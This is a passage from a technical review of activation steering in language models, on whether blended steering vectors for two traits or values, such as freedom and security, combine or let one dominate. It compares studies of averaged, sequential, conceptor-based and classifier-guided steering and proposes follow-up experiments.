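|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

With independent vectors, all three traits moved slightly in the intended direction while perplexity nearly tripled. Sequential adaptive steering, which trains the vectors one after another, worked much better. The classifier for each later trait learns from a mix of ordinary activations and activations with the earlier vectors added at random strengths, so it has to find a direction that still identifies its trait when those vectors are active.

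Hoppe and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overlap, since the cosines between the vectors were much smaller after sequential training. That is plausible, but the new vectors were also trained on activations closer to those they would be applied to, which could help even if the overlap stayed the same.

Removing overlap by simple projection, as in the orthogonalised method, would be a bad idea for freedom and security. If the two vectors have length one and cosine c, taking the freedom component out of v_S and adding the rest to v_F gives

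v_F + (v_S − c·v_F) = (1 − c)v_F + v_S

Xu and Sun found a cosine of 0.90 for their ethical vectors in two models. At that value, the blend is 0.1v_F + v_S, which has a cosine above 0.99 with v_S. An experimenter who trimmed v_S to stop the vectors interfering would be steering almost purely toward security, or toward freedom if they had trimmed v_F instead.

Wicaksana and colleagues compared steering with an averaged vector to steering with separate vectors at separate layers. They measured each trait's steerability, the slope of its score as the steering strength rises. For four traits in Llama 3.1-8B, the slopes ranged from −0.001 to 0.026 with the average of ordinary difference vectors, and from 0.039 to 0.216 with each vector at its own fixed layer. The researchers attribute the lower slopes to destructive interference among the averaged vectors.

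Dilution may explain more than half of this gap, because averaging four vectors leaves each at a quarter of its strength. The mean slope under the averaged vector was about 0.016. Four times that is 0.062, compared with 0.096 for separate layers. This correction assumes that effects grow in proportion to strength. To attribute the difference to interference, the experiment would have needed to test the averaged vector at four times the strength.

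The paper's own method, SYNC, chooses layers while the model writes. At each token, it measures how far the activations at each layer have moved toward each trait's vector, relative to the other traits, and adds each vector where its trait stands out most. SYNC had the highest steerability in 21 of 28 comparisons, and its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant in 15. However, most of the gain in the ablation came from another part of SYNC, which adds the average of all the trait vectors at every layer while the model reads the prompt. Averaging can therefore be useful, at least when enough of the averaged vector is added.

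Stronger steering was sometimes less balanced. In Mistral 7B, the averaged vector gave slopes of 0.206 for making things up and 0.154 for sycophancy. SYNC raised the slope for making things up to 0.633, but the slope for sycophancy fell to −0.014. The average of the two slopes rose, so on its own it would not show that sycophancy had stopped responding.

### What decides which target wins

Unequal vector lengths are the easiest cause to remove. Kang and colleagues found that vectors for an output language grow much longer in later layers, while vectors for conciseness stay comparatively short. Scaling both to length one removes this imbalance, but Subbiah and colleagues still found a gap of 10 to 13 points between the two traits in three of their four unit-length settings. Each gap is within about two standard errors of zero, so these results are at best suggestive of another cause.

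Some targets are easier to steer towards than others. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest styles in both models the researchers tested, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions such as "if" and "then" were among the ten hardest. The difficulty with conditionals is discouraging for synthesis, because an answer that says when freedom gives way to security is likely to use them. Ease also depends on the task. The effects of many vectors changed substantially when the researchers moved from short general questions to summaries and emails, so weights that balance freedom and security in essays may not balance them in answers to legal questions.

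The evidence about overlap is harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. Steering for language and conciseness together generally worked less well than asking for both in the prompt, and the results varied more between languages than when language was combined with another behaviour. They suggest that vectors may need to be nearly at right angles to combine well, because the cosines between the language and conciseness vectors were slightly positive in late layers. But they added the vectors in early and middle layers, so overlap in late layers is at most an indirect explanation. They call their evidence for this idea preliminary.

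Having vectors at right angles matters most when someone wants to control two targets independently. If the aim is to raise both, a positive cosine should help, because each vector also pushes along the other. This would fit the experiments with instructions, where the effects of similar values added up. If freedom and security vectors have a high cosine, steering with both should be more likely to cause a generic shift than to favour either value.

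The model's default scores can make one value appear to win even when both vectors work equally well. In the sequential condition of Hoppe and colleagues, agreeableness fell by 1.38 points while extraversion rose by only 0.70. But agreeableness started at 4.00 and could fall by 3.00, while extraversion started at 3.50 and could rise by only 1.50. Agreeableness therefore moved 46% of the available distance and extraversion 47%. A study without a baseline can't make this correction, which is why Spielberg's apparent dominance over Scorsese is hard to interpret.

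The prompt also affects which trait a blended vector brings out. Wicaksana and colleagues steered Llama toward three traits at once (malice, making things up and sycophancy) and scored each answer for the trait its prompt was designed to elicit and for the other two. With an average of vectors trained for steering, the mean slope was 0.75 for the trait the prompt invited and 0.13 for the others. The same blend of freedom and security could similarly bring out freedom in response to a question about secret police and security in response to one about a bomb plot, in which case neither value would win in general.

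None of the five studies fully separates these causes. Subbiah and colleagues come closest because they have single-trait scores, a method that uses vectors of equal length and a method that removes overlap. To separate the causes, they would also need to report scores for each pair and for unsteered text, and run the single vectors at the strengths used in the blends. Their 36 vectors allow 630 pairs, enough to test whether the gap between two traits in a blend equals the gap between their separate effects. If it does, ease of steering and the model's default would be enough to explain which trait wins. If the gap also grows with the cosine between the vectors, overlap probably contributes.

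The same set of styles could provide a first test of opposing values, since it includes formal and informal tones and short and long sentences. The test would require rebuilding those vectors against neutral text, because a vector for "formal minus not formal" and one for "informal minus not informal" may largely cancel each other.

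## What is the best evidence that a blend can join two concepts?

The best evidence comes from concepts that don't conflict, such as winning a competition and breaking a leg. In several experiments, a model received two concepts through its activations or its input and produced coherent output that drew on both. But none of the researchers steered a language model toward two opposing values at once and scored whether its text related the two.

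### Mixing two sentences

One of the earliest and most striking examples is from 2023, when a researcher trained FLAN-T5 to describe how people would feel in various situations. FLAN-T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The researcher ran the encoder on two situations and added the activations for the second to those for the first after one of the encoder's 12 blocks. When the researcher mixed the activations for winning a poetry competition and breaking a leg equally after the ninth block, the model described pain, surprise and "a sense of triumph for overcoming a challenging physical and mental challenge".

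The idea of overcoming something appears in neither input and connects the two, so in conceptual blending theory it would count as emergent. Five of the published mixtures combine a success with an accident at equal strength, and only this one relates the two events. Two of the others list feelings that suit both events, such as disappointment and pride, and two describe only the satisfaction of succeeding. Even in the successful blend, the triumph disappeared when the researcher raised the weight on the broken leg from 1 to 1.5, and the person felt "devastated, upset, and a bit scared".

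The researcher's impression was that mixing at later blocks combined the concepts better, while mixing at early blocks tended to produce strange juxtapositions. The layers after the mixing could still be what combines the concepts, even though later mixing leaves fewer of them, because even a mixture made after the last encoder block passes through the whole decoder.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Nobody scored the answers for integration. Pride and pain also don't compete, since a person can feel both. The method added the activations for a whole sentence, which contain much more detail than an average over a hundred texts about freedom.

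### Averaging persona vectors

BILLY, a 2026 method from Pai and colleagues, is much closer to an equal blend. Wicaksana and colleagues describe it as averaging the vectors for several personas and adding the result at a single layer, so that the model draws on several creative perspectives at once. Averaging is more practical than adding the vectors at full strength, because a sum can grow with every persona and push the activations too far from their normal range.

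Creative work is a favourable case for averaging because drawing on both perspectives gives a model more material without requiring it to decide when one should give way. A list of ideas for a new park, for example, can include both a botanist's suggestion and an architect's.

Wicaksana and colleagues compared their own method with BILLY's averaging, using undesirable traits instead of creative personas. Their results suggest that vector quality can matter more than the averaging. The table gives the slope of each trait's score as steering strength rises, for averages of three vectors in Llama 3.1-8B.

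| Vectors in the average | Malice | Making things up | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference vectors | 0.011 | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| Vectors trained for steering | 0.139 | 1.376 | 0.731 |

The researchers rescaled the trained vectors to match the lengths of the ordinary ones, so length does not explain the gap. Giving each trained vector its own layer produced slopes of 0.315, 1.518 and 0.726, so averaging weakened the effect only slightly for two of the three traits. A weak result from a blend of ordinary freedom and security vectors would therefore not show that averaging cannot work.

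But trained vectors did not always help. For four other traits, including power-seeking, their average gave slopes of at most 0.046 in the same model. Earlier research is also mixed. According to Wicaksana and colleagues, one group tried eight ways of merging vectors for broad behaviours, and all eight steered less reliably than single vectors. Another group added trained vectors in pairs and preserved both behaviours.

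None of these scores measures integration.

### What image models add

Joined concepts are easier to recognise in a picture than in a text. A text-to-image model turns the prompt into a set of vectors, called an embedding, and uses it to guide the gradual removal of noise from a random image. Averaging the embeddings of "lion" and "cat" closely resembles steering with an equal blend, although it changes the model's input rather than its activations partway through.

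*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) compared this averaging with three methods that keep the prompts separate. One switches from the first prompt to the second partway through, another alternates between them at successive steps, and the third gives each prompt to a different part of the network. For each of 22 pairs of concepts, 100 participants ranked the pictures by how well each one blended the two concepts.

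Averaging came last overall. Participants preferred switching over averaging in 61% of comparisons, alternating in 60%, and splitting the prompts across the network in 55%. But for pairs from the same class, such as two animals or two foods, no method was significantly better than averaging.

Averaging may work when two concepts are close. Zhou, Shen and Wang (2025) make this claim about blending in general in *FreeBlend*, based on their impression of the pictures. They observe that cats and dogs blend easily, a cactus and a rose give a picture leaning toward one of them, and an airplane and a bird usually leave one concept dominant. They did not measure how the quality of a blend changes with the distance between the concepts.

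The rankings only weakly support the claim. They compare methods with each other, so they don't show that averaging produced better pictures of animals than of mixed pairs. The result for same-class pairs also depends a good deal on one pair, a rabbit and a lion, for which more than half of the participants ranked averaging first. Averaging came last for famous buildings, even though the Leaning Tower of Pisa and Big Ben are both towers, so being similar in kind is evidently not enough.

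Concepts that are close in topic, such as freedom and security, can still conflict. The only clearly opposed pair that Zhou and colleagues discuss is water and fire. Averaging the two text embeddings produced a picture of stone, which doesn't obviously relate them. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates that the midpoint of two opposites may represent something else.

The success of the methods that keep the prompts separate is probably more useful for steering. Wicaksana and colleagues similarly found that giving each vector its own layer often worked better than averaging. If blending freedom and security doesn't work, an experimenter could add the two vectors at different layers or alternate between them from token to token.

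### Combining concepts with a logical AND

A conceptor, the matrix that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use for steering, represents a concept as a soft region of activation space instead of a single direction. To build one, they record activations for texts about the concept and find the main directions along which those activations lie. If σ is the average squared size of the activations along a direction, the conceptor multiplies that direction by

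γ = σ/(σ + α⁻²)

where α is a setting called the aperture. The factor is near 1 for a direction that the texts use heavily and near 0 for one they barely use.

The AND of two conceptors A and B should keep only the directions that both of them keep. Its formula is

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The formula is easiest to follow when both conceptors have the same main directions. If A multiplies a direction by a and B multiplies it by b, their AND multiplies it by

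1/(1/a + 1/b − 1) = ab/(a + b − ab)

Conceptors can also be combined with OR, which keeps the directions that either conceptor keeps. The table compares both operations with a plain average of the two factors.

| Factor in A | Factor in B | AND | Average | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The last step is to multiply the model's activation by the combined conceptor and, optionally, mix the result with the original activation. A conceptor built from 200 sentences has a factor of exactly zero for most directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The inverses in the AND formula therefore don't exist, and the software has to handle those directions in some other way.

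Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the operation with multiple-choice questions on Gemma-2-2B, a small model. A typical question was what the federal government's top priority should be. One of its four options matched both concepts, two matched one concept each, and one was neutral. The researchers wrote 300 questions for each pair of concepts and read the model's probabilities for the four answer letters.

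| Pair of concepts | Overlap of their main directions | "Both" option, no steering | "Both" option, AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning and sentiment | about 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | about 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

These increases are small but encouraging. For political leaning and sentiment, part of the increase came from probability lost by the neutral option. Among the other three options, the share of "both" rose from about 32% to 37%. However, the model did not choose "both" more often. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from each method's best setting.

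The same algebra was better at separating concepts than at joining them. When the researchers combined the abortion conceptor with the negated LGBTQ conceptor, the probability of the abortion-only option rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and that of the LGBTQ-rights-only option fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Both changes were larger than the effect of AND on the "both" option.

The concepts in these pairs were not opposed. Each conceptor came from texts on both sides of its issue, so the abortion conceptor represents the topic and not a position on it. Combining it with the conceptor for LGBTQ rights joins two topics that often appear together in politics.

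An experimenter could build one conceptor from texts that defend freedom and another from texts that defend security. Their AND would probably combine the two values poorly, because it would keep what both sets of texts use, such as vocabulary about the state, and remove whatever only one set uses. By comparison, an equal blend of two vectors at right angles keeps half of each. The OR is more promising because it would keep the directions that either set of texts uses, but the experiments covered only AND and its combination with negation. Any conceptor can only preserve what is already in the activation, so even the OR can't add security if the prompt doesn't make the model represent it.

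### Why matching both concepts is not enough

In a version of the four-option test for freedom and security, the option that matches both might be "Protect private messages and let the police read more of them." A model steered toward both values could prefer this option because it mentions both, even though its two halves conflict. That preference would be evidence of a generic shift toward the two topics, but would not show that the model had noticed the conflict.

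The test also supplies the combination, so the model only has to assign a higher probability to one letter. To write a synthesis, it would have to come up with a condition itself, such as a judge's approval.

A better multiple-choice test would mention both values in every option and vary only how the option relates them. One option could state a condition for reading messages, another could praise both values without connecting them, and a third could deny that they ever conflict. If the blend raised the probability of the first option more than either vector alone did, that would be some evidence for synthesis, though weaker than a condition the model wrote itself.

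### Following a classifier toward two targets

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, propose K-Steering, which replaces fixed vectors with a small neural network. They train the network to recognise which of several tones or debate styles an activation comes from. For each style, the network computes a score. To steer toward two styles with scores g₁ and g₂, K-Steering moves the activation h in the direction that raises their average fastest:

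h′ = h + η∇(g₁ + g₂)/2

where η is the step size and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to h. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single step still adds a blend of two directions. What changes is that both directions depend on the activation, and therefore on the prompt. This addresses one weakness of an ordinary blended vector, which is the same whether the question is about secret police or a bomb plot.

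If K-Steering's network were trained only to distinguish freedom from security, it would learn a meaningful difference between their scores, g_F − g_S, but the sum g_F + g_S could be almost anything. This is because the network learns from probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Adding neutral texts as a third class would fix this. K-Steering can also move away from a class, so the experimenter could raise (g_F + g_S)/2 − g_N, where g_N is the score for neutral text. This is the counterpart of blending two vectors that each contrast one value with neutral text.

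To evaluate the method, Oozeer and colleagues trained another classifier on the model's final layer and measured how much steering raised the average probability of the target styles. The table gives the results for two targets.

| Model and styles | Averaged vectors | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, tones | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B, tones | 0.12 | 0.09 |
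| OLMo 2 7B, debate styles | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, debate styles | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The paper claims that K-Steering outperformed averaged vectors for every model and number of targets, but Mistral with two targets is an exception. On debate styles, the two methods performed almost equally well in OLMo, which is a fairly good result for plain averaging.

K-Steering's gains were much smaller with more targets. For debate styles, they fell from 0.56 with one target to 0.25 with two, in large part because the maximum possible gain also fell. The classifier's probabilities for the ten debate styles add up to 1, so their unsteered average is 0.10. A single target can rise from there to 1, a gain of 0.90, but two targets can average at most 0.50, a gain of 0.40. K-Steering therefore achieved about 62% of the possible gain in both cases, so adding a second target did not make it less effective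 on this measure.

The measure can't show that both styles were present. If one style completely displaced the other, the classifier could give one target a probability of 1 and the other 0, and their average would still be 0.50, the maximum.

A judge model's ratings are more relevant here, because the judge read the text and rated how clearly the target styles appeared in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, K-Steering scored 0.24 to 0.33 with two targets and averaged vectors scored 0.14 to 0.32. These ratings cover only the combinations for which the classifier measured the largest difference between the methods. Even there, the judge and the classifier favoured the same method in only 10 of 15 comparisons across all numbers of targets, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15).

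Most of the targets were compatible. The closest pair to opposites was a formal, technical expert tone and a casual tone, but the published averages pool this pair with all the others. One debate style, in which the speaker concedes a minor point and then moves to a stronger argument, has some of the structure of a synthesis. A useful experiment would test whether steering toward that style alone produces more conditional answers about surveillance than steering with a blend of freedom and security.

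### Joining values in the text

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) works with values that can conflict, including self-direction and security, but combines them outside the steered model. For each question, a classifier picks the six most relevant values from a pool of 31. A Llama model, steered with one value's vector at a time, then writes a comment for each value, and a main model reads the six comments and writes an answer. The main model only has to read text, so it can be ChatGPT, whose activations outsiders can't change.

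Zheng and colleagues chose this design because they think that combining several steering directions in a single answer is unstable and dilutes the values. Subbiah and colleagues found that trait expression fell when they combined style vectors, which supports the claim about dilution.

They measured how many of the relevant values the final answer covered on a set of health questions. The table compares VISPA with the main model alone and with Ethos, which prompts a model to play several personas and needs no steering.

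| Main model | Alone | Prompted personas | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 23% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 44% | 37% |

VISPA covered more values than the prompted personas did on five of the seven main models. On more general questions, tested with Llama 2 13B, the two were nearly equal, at 30.3% and 30.0%.

Coverage can be as high when an answer puts values side by side as when it combines them. If a final answer did say when privacy should give way, the main model would have worked that out from a comment on each value. This method may be good enough for a developer who can generate seven texts instead of one, but it isn't evidence that a model can join two values given as a blended vector.

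### A computation that uses both values

A blend can produce a synthesis by itself only if some later layer uses both values as inputs to one computation. A simple example would be a unit that becomes active only when freedom and security are both present. Whether a blend could reveal such a unit depends on the angle between the two vectors.

Suppose v_F and v_S have length one, and the unit measures how far the added vector points along each. The table gives both measurements, freedom first, when v_F and v_S are at right angles and when their cosine is 0.9, which makes them about as close to each other as Xu and Sun's ethical vectors are.

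| Added vector | Cosine of 0 | Cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| v_F alone | 1, 0 | 1, 0.9 |
| v_S alone | 0, 1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Equal blend | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95 |

If the vectors are at right angles, a unit that responds only when both measurements exceed 0.4 would respond to the blend but not to either vector alone. If their cosine is 0.9, it would respond to all three. Experimenters looking for synthesis should therefore start with clearly distinct vectors.

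Joining two values takes more than detecting that both are present. A rule such as "read the messages only if a judge has seen evidence" also depends on the facts of the case, so the computation has to combine the two values with information from the prompt. The additivity test alone can't show that it does.

A sensible first test would use concepts for which there is a right answer. For example, an experimenter could blend vectors for France and Japan, tell the model that somebody has two countries in mind, and ask it to name the one with more people. The experimenter would then use the same blend and ask for the one with fewer people. If one vector dominated, the model would tend to name the same country both times. The model would have to compare the two countries to answer "Japan" and then "France".

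The experimenter would need to test many pairs of countries and check that neither vector alone produces the right answers. Success would show that a model can use both halves of a blend in one comparison, at least for facts it knows well. The experimenter would then blend freedom and security and check whether this makes the model's verdicts depend more on the facts of the case.
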